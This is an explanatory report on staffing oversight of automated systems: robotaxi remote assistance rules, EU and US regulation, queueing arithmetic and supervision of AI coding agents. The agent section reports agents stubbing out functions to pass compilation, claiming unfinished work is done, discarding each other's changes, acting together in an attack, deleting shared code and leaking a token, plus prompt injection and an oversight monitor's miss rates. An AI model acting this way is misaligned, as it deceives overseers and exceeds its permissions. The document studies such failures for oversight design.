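California lets each company decide how many remote assistants to use. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, a company that uses remote assistance must describe how it assigns requests and how it calculates the number of assistants it needs at a given time (California DMV). The provisions on remote assistants set no ratio of assistants to cars and no deadline for answering a request. Assistants must be trained and certified for each type of request they handle. They also need a valid driving licence, which may be foreign, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

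For remote drivers, the company must also assess the risk of fatigue and describe how it will reduce that risk. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but according to the Assembly's paper, remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit.

From 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, California sets deadlines for dealing with emergency services. Someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. Firefighters or police standing beside a car must be able to reach remote staff through the car's voice link within 30 seconds. If an emergency official tells a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

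These deadlines address a real failure, since one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line during the San Francisco blackout. But they don't cover the cars' own requests for help, so a company could answer every call from the fire service on time while a car waited in a traffic lane for half an hour for an assistant.

The new reports on stranded cars have a similar gap. A company must report how long a car was immobilised, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Only about 64 of the 1,593 stops during the blackout ended that way, so the reports would have contained little information about the overloaded assistants.

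The regulator's new powers may matter more. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that the regulator can now restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. It can also require a person in the car. According to the California State Assembly, a company can ask the regulator to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problems that led to the restriction. The regulator can therefore reduce the number of cars if a company's remote staff can't keep up, without deciding how many assistants would have been enough.

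The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no ratio of supervisors to vehicles, though much of the detail depends on further regulations. The Act provides for licensed operators of vehicles that travel with nobody in charge on board. These operators are responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

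The FAA has moved in the same direction for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. Its August 2025 proposal, Part 108, would replace many individual waivers with general rules. A company would be responsible for its whole operation, and staff called flight coordinators would oversee the flights. The proposal sets no single national ratio of drones to coordinators, but it would limit a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval to 100 active drones, however many staff it has. Until such rules take effect, companies need waivers or exemptions.

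Senator Markey's office (2026) announced on 31 March that he would soon introduce a bill on remote assistance in cars, after companies refused to tell him how often their cars needed help. The bill would set federal standards for where assistants work, how long signals take, what qualifications assistants need and what companies must report. The announcement does not mention a minimum number of assistants. Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices under its existing powers.

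### The EU's general duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, override its output, stop it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The amount of oversight must match the risk, the setting and how independently the system works. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

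Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. At least two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. The rule doesn't limit how many matches they can check in an hour, so two tired reviewers with a thousand matches to check would still meet it, though they might not meet the broader duty of effective oversight.

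The Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves certain purposes, such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure. The high-risk category also includes safety components of some products that need an independent assessment before sale, such as many medical devices. The software of a surgical robot could therefore come under Article 14. The article generally doesn't apply directly to cars and drones, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. The European Commission must take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws.

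None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

A duty this general can apply to very different machines, but it gives an inspector little to measure. In the earlier example, a supervisor who spends one minute an hour on each of 60 robots can answer all their requests but has no time to notice faults they don't report. Two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as effective oversight, which depends on how much harm an unreported fault could do.

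### The same fleet on a quiet day and in a storm

Fixed ratios and performance standards can require the same number of staff in easy conditions and very different numbers in hard ones. Suppose a company has 300 driverless taxis in one city. On a quiet day, each drives for 59 minutes before needing one minute of help, which keeps an average of five assistants busy. In a storm, each drives for only ten minutes before needing two minutes of help, which keeps an average of 50 busy.

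The table compares two fixed ratios with a rule requiring the company to answer 95 per cent of requests within 30 seconds. The staffing figures for that rule come from a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random and vary in length.

| Rule | People on duty, quiet day | People on duty, storm | Average wait in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 cars per person | 100 | 100 | Almost none |
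| At most 40 cars per person | 8 | 8 | 63 minutes |
| 95% of requests answered within 30 seconds | 8 | About 55 | A few seconds |

On the quiet day, the 40 to 1 limit and the response-time standard both require eight people. In the storm, the company with eight people still complies with the 40 to 1 limit, even though its cars stand in the road for an hour at a time. Under the response-time standard, it would have to find 47 more people or keep only about 30 cars on the road.

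The 3 to 1 limit provides enough people for the storm, but at a typical moment on a quiet day, 95 of the 100 have no requests to answer. Employing 100 people instead of eight costs an extra $2,760 an hour at the illustrative wage of $30, or about $24 million a year. The limit also gives the company less reason to improve its cars, because it would have to employ the same number of people even if the cars needed help half as often.

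### Inspecting and evading the rules

The strongest argument for a fixed ratio is that it is easy to check. An inspector can count the people in a control room and compare that with the number of cars on the road, without having to understand the software or trust the company's records. A low limit on cars per supervisor also guarantees spare staff for emergencies nobody predicted.

However, companies could evade a required ratio more easily than it might seem. The delivery company described at the start had ratios from about one to 130, depending on which people and machines were counted. A company could name its customer service staff as safety officers, or have one person serve two fleets. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify which job counts, require the people counted to be free to do it, and count the cars in service at the same moment.

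Response times are harder to check because the evidence is in the company's own logs. The regulator also has to define when a response time starts and ends. If an automatic "request received" message counts as an answer, the company can meet the standard without helping anyone. If any human reply counts, assistants may rush and give more wrong answers, like the one that sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

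A company can also shorten its queue by programming its cars to ask for help less often. This may be a real improvement, or it may mean that more mistakes go unreported, and response times would look equally good either way. A regulator would need to audit recordings of ordinary driving and check a sample of answers to help requests, in addition to measuring response times.

A backlog limit is harder to manipulate if it counts stopped cars as well as open requests. Suppose the company must stop taking new passengers whenever more than 15 of its 300 cars are waiting. If the storm hits the whole city at once, the cars send about 30 requests a minute at first, while eight assistants can answer four between them, so the company would pass the limit in about 35 seconds. The limit is a useful alarm, but it comes too late to prevent a long queue because the cars already carrying passengers still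 need help. A storm that builds over an hour gives the company more time to act.

A regulator can use a surge test to check whether the company is prepared for an emergency before one happens. The regulator could have all 300 cars request help at once in a simulation and require the company to deal with every case within ten minutes. If each case takes two minutes, that requires 60 people, while eight people would need 75 minutes. The company could pass by showing that it can bring in enough trained staff, or that one instruction can resolve most of the cases. The regulator should choose the time of the test, since a company that knows the date could schedule extra staff just for the test.

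### Matching the rule to the job

A fixed limit makes most sense where a person has to give each machine continuous attention. Nobody can safely steer two cars through traffic at once, so Germany's limit of one vehicle at a time costs a company little and prevents an obvious danger. A low ratio of cars to supervisors can also be reasonable for a new service whose cars may fail without sending an alert. A supervisor with three cars can at least try to watch them all, which a response-time standard would not require. The Tempe crash shows that the regulator would also have to check that supervisors were watching.

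For cars that can stop safely and ask for help, performance standards are better than a fixed ratio, because the number of people needed can change roughly sevenfold between a quiet day and a storm. A regulator could allow a new company only a few cars per supervisor at first, then more as it passes surge tests and publishes its response times. This is somewhat like the FAA's waivers, which allow more drones per pilot under conditions on where and how the drones fly. California could use its existing powers to do something similar, by limiting a company's fleet until the company shows that its assistants can keep up in bad conditions.

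## How much of this carries over to software agents and other automated systems?

The fan-out calculation also works for software agents, but their supervisors spend much of their time checking finished work rather than freeing stuck machines. A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Its work often looks complete, and a person has to check whether it is. At one software company that adopted agents, the number of code changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

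### How long can an agent work alone?

An agent's neglect time is how long its work stays acceptable without human attention, which can be much shorter than the time it can run. Suppose someone asks an agent to add a payment page to a website. After 20 minutes it makes a wrong assumption about refunds, then spends 40 minutes writing code based on that assumption. The agent ran for an hour, but its neglect time was 20 minutes. The simple robots in Olsen and Goodrich's field of rocks stopped at the first obstacle, so their user could see when they needed help, but an agent's user may have to read its work to find out.

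Two published figures are easy to mistake for neglect time. One is running time, or how long an agent works before it stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that half of these stretches, called turns, lasted less than about 45 seconds in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

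The other figure is the difficulty of a task, expressed as the time a person would need for it. According to The Decoder, the research organisation METR estimated that one Claude model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Anthropic points out that the five hours are not a measure of how long the model runs. They are not a measure of neglect time either, since a supervisor would have to check every result to find the half that failed.

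Interaction time for an agent includes writing the instructions, answering questions, reading the result and explaining what to change. Wait time is how long an agent sits idle, after finishing or asking for permission, before anybody looks. Waiting is usually less harmful for an agent than for a robot, because an idle program does not block an ambulance or drain a battery. An agent that answers urgent customer complaints is an exception.

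In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and adapted Sheridan's stages of supervision to what they saw. Their version adds reviewing the result, fixing it by hand and waiting. The developers saved effort by planning more carefully, having other agents do some of the checking and writing down recurring instructions for reuse.

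### Why a faster agent can lower fan-out

If an agent works acceptably for 30 minutes, and its developer then needs 15 minutes to review the result and set the next task, fan-out is 30/15 + 1 = 3. The invented figures below show what happens when the agent improves.

| Agent | Works alone | Review and next task | Fan-out | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 | 4 |
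| Twice as fast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 | 4 |
| Twice as fast and easier to review | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 | 12 |

Doubling the agent's speed lowers fan-out and leaves output unchanged, because every task still takes 15 minutes of the developer's attention. Making the work easier to review triples output. Longer tasks do not help by themselves either, because an agent that works for two hours and produces work that takes an hour to review still has a fan-out of 3.

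### Human review as a bottleneck

The best evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. It uses records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to the shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before they are added. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

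The company reached its goal after ten months. Active developers went from about 21 pull requests a month each to about 44, and the company's total grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The number of pull requests also grew, and combining that growth with these shares gives a rough estimate of how the amount of review work changed.

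| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments increased by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. People apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work went to software or got a quick approval.

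This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, but these measures don't capture faults that take months to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

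The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. Developers chose when to start using AI. To separate its effect from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46 per cent. The review figures are simple trends at one company, with no such comparison.

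Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Another person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30 per cent of those from people running fleets of agents. That group's review rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents explain at most part of the gap.

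Developers find it hard to check agents' work even when the agents reduce their workload. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83 per cent said agents reduced their workload, but 59 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Forty-one per cent said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken. These are self-reports, but they fit the idea that neglect time often ends before the agent stops.

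Automated reviewers help developers review code, but they also add comments that developers need to check. Among developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

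Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can let it approve actions automatically. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that new users let it approve every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

These findings are compatible, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it to stop one. The Decoder interprets the same data as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often, which is also fair, since they let more than nine in ten turns run without interruption. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so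 much of the supervision depended on the agent recognising its own uncertainty.

The study describes what users did across a very large number of interactions, but it doesn't assess whether they were right to do it. An interruption might correct a serious mistake or just change the request. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have adjusted the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product. People who dislike working this way may also have stopped using the product before they became experienced.

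OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at more difficult work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. Software judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI did not report how long the interventions took, and one could be anything from a single sentence to an afternoon of corrections. The figure therefore shows that neglect time often ended before the task did, but not how many agents a person could supervise.

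OpenAI also reports that its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. That would be about three agents at a time per person if the agents ran only during office hours, or about one if they ran around the clock. Use varied widely, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day and the top tenth more than $7,000.

### One engineer and 64 agents

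*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much higher ratio. Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had agents translate it from one programming language to another. He used about 50 workflows over 11 days, each a repeating sequence of tasks for a group of agents. At most four workflows ran at once, with 16 agents in each, so his peak supervision ratio was 4 to 1 counting workflows, or 64 to 1 counting agents.

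Sumner mostly gave orders to whole groups, as the swarm commanders did. In a typical workflow, one agent made a change, two others checked it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections, so half of the agents were reviewers. When something went wrong, he had the agents' shared instructions changed instead of correcting the code by hand. Once, agents told to make the code compile began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. They stopped after a new rule for the reviewing agents and a few hours of work.

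Checking was possible at this scale because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do. Bun also had tests with more than a million checks, which worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for it and tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files.

Even so, most of the time went into making the code work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents translated more than half a million lines in about two days, but none of it ran yet. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days and read a lot of the code, but he could not have reviewed it all. The final change added about a million lines, which would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read at 500 lines an hour.

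The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year. His account is good evidence that one expert can direct dozens of agents on a task with thorough tests, but it covers only one project, and he works for Anthropic, which made the agents. Expecting the same ratio would be risky for a task such as designing a new product, where there is no existing program to compare the results with.

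### Where the comparison with robots fails

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each of two reviewing agents misses 10 per cent of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10 per cent still get through. Sumner's reviewing agents saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it, which probably made them more critical, but they ran on the same kind of model as the agents they checked. Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, a problem the reviewers and tests had repeatedly missed. Driverless cars with the same software also share mistakes, though other people on the street can notice them.

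Agents can also affect one another. Two minutes into the full translation, some of Sumner's agents began hiding or discarding others' unfinished changes. Agents may even act together, as many of OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A supervisor therefore cannot safely assume that agents work independently, and the queueing calculations for ordinary days depend on that assumption.

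Stopping protects less reliably for software agents than for vehicles. A car that pulls over no longer moves towards anyone, but stopping an agent doesn't help if it has already sent a confidential file to the wrong customer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a live database.

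Many digital actions are easier to reverse than physical ones. A developer, for example, can restore yesterday's version of a file. Office work has fewer such protections than programming. An agent's draft reply to a customer is easy to correct until it is sent, and a mistaken payment can be slow to recover. Office tasks also seldom come with extensive automatic checks, so the evidence from programming probably overstates how many office agents one person could supervise.

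A software agent's environment is easier to control than a street. A company can withhold permission to delete files, give the agent a copy of a database instead of the real one, or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The company can also try a change on the copy and keep it only if the tests pass. A taxi company can't do that with a trip across San Francisco. These controls are like the fence around a mine, but without the cost of building one at every site.

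Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs new settings for each additional thing the agent has to do, and that internet access breaks the isolation. Internet access also creates a hazard that mining trucks do not face. Somebody can plant instructions on a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them instead of its user's. An agent that was reliable with a company's own documents could therefore fail when it first handles outside email.

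### Approve, intervene or audit?

People who agree that agents need human oversight disagree about when a person should be involved. A person might approve every consequential action, intervene only when something seems wrong, or leave routine checking to software and audit the results. The EU's duty of effective oversight does not determine which approach to use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independent an agent is regardless of its capabilities, so even a very capable agent could be required to ask permission.

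Approval is the only one of the three that has a person judge an action before it can do harm, which matters most for irreversible actions. The main objection is that people who are asked too often stop thinking about their answers. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code accept 93 per cent of its requests and gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone does not prove this, because most of the requests may deserve approval. But careful approval takes time. If an agent asks every three minutes and the supervisor responds within 15 seconds, fan-out is 13. If the supervisor needs a minute to understand the request, fan-out is 4. A company that assigns 13 such agents to each person therefore leaves too little time to understand the requests.

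Those who favour intervention by exception can answer that attention is limited and should go where it makes a difference. A supervisor who isn't approving file renames has time to notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem. Experienced users seem to move towards this way of working on their own. But it fails when neither the agent nor the supervisor recognises the problem. Agents often report unfinished work as complete, and people who watch for rare faults miss many of them. If the agent works fast, it may also be too late to intervene by the time the supervisor has read what it is doing.

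Automated monitors can check every action at any hour and, unlike human reviewers, can grow in number with the agents' output. Anthropic built one for Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit the project's own code without a check, since users can reverse the edits. Before a riskier action, a separate model compares it with the user's request. This model does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

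In tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A quicker first check on its own missed only 6.6 per cent but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, much like the robot detectors that caught more failures but also raised more false alarms.

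False alarms take up less of a supervisor's time with software agents than with robots. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task, and the system alerts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 100,000 actions would produce about 400 false alarms, and a person wouldn't have to respond to most of them. The monitor would still miss 17 of the 100 dangerous actions.

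The main objection to monitors is that people may learn of a serious mistake only in an audit, after the harm. A monitor that shares the agent's weaknesses would miss some kinds of mistake every time, and an audit could also miss them if the auditors no longer understand the work. Anthropic says its monitor does not replace careful human review for high-stakes systems. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track which code people have stopped reading.

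Combining the three methods usually makes more sense than choosing one. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them irreversible, and a person needs an hour to review its finished work. The supervisor has 336 minutes a day, 70 per cent of eight hours.

| Arrangement | Time on actions | Time on finished work | Agents per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 1,000 actions, 15 seconds each | 250 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 |
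| Approve the 10 irreversible ones, 2 minutes each, and audit 20 others, 1 minute each | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 |
| Check no actions | 0 minutes | 60 minutes | 5 |

The combined arrangement gives each irreversible action eight times as much attention and still triples the number of agents. Dropping the remaining checks would add only two more agents, because reviewing the finished work takes most of the time.

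The arrangement depends on knowing which actions are irreversible, which is not always obvious. The same command can delete a test copy or the only copy. According to Anthropic, agents sometimes mistake a shared resource for a test one, so the company deploying them should set the permissions itself instead of relying on the agent to tell the difference.
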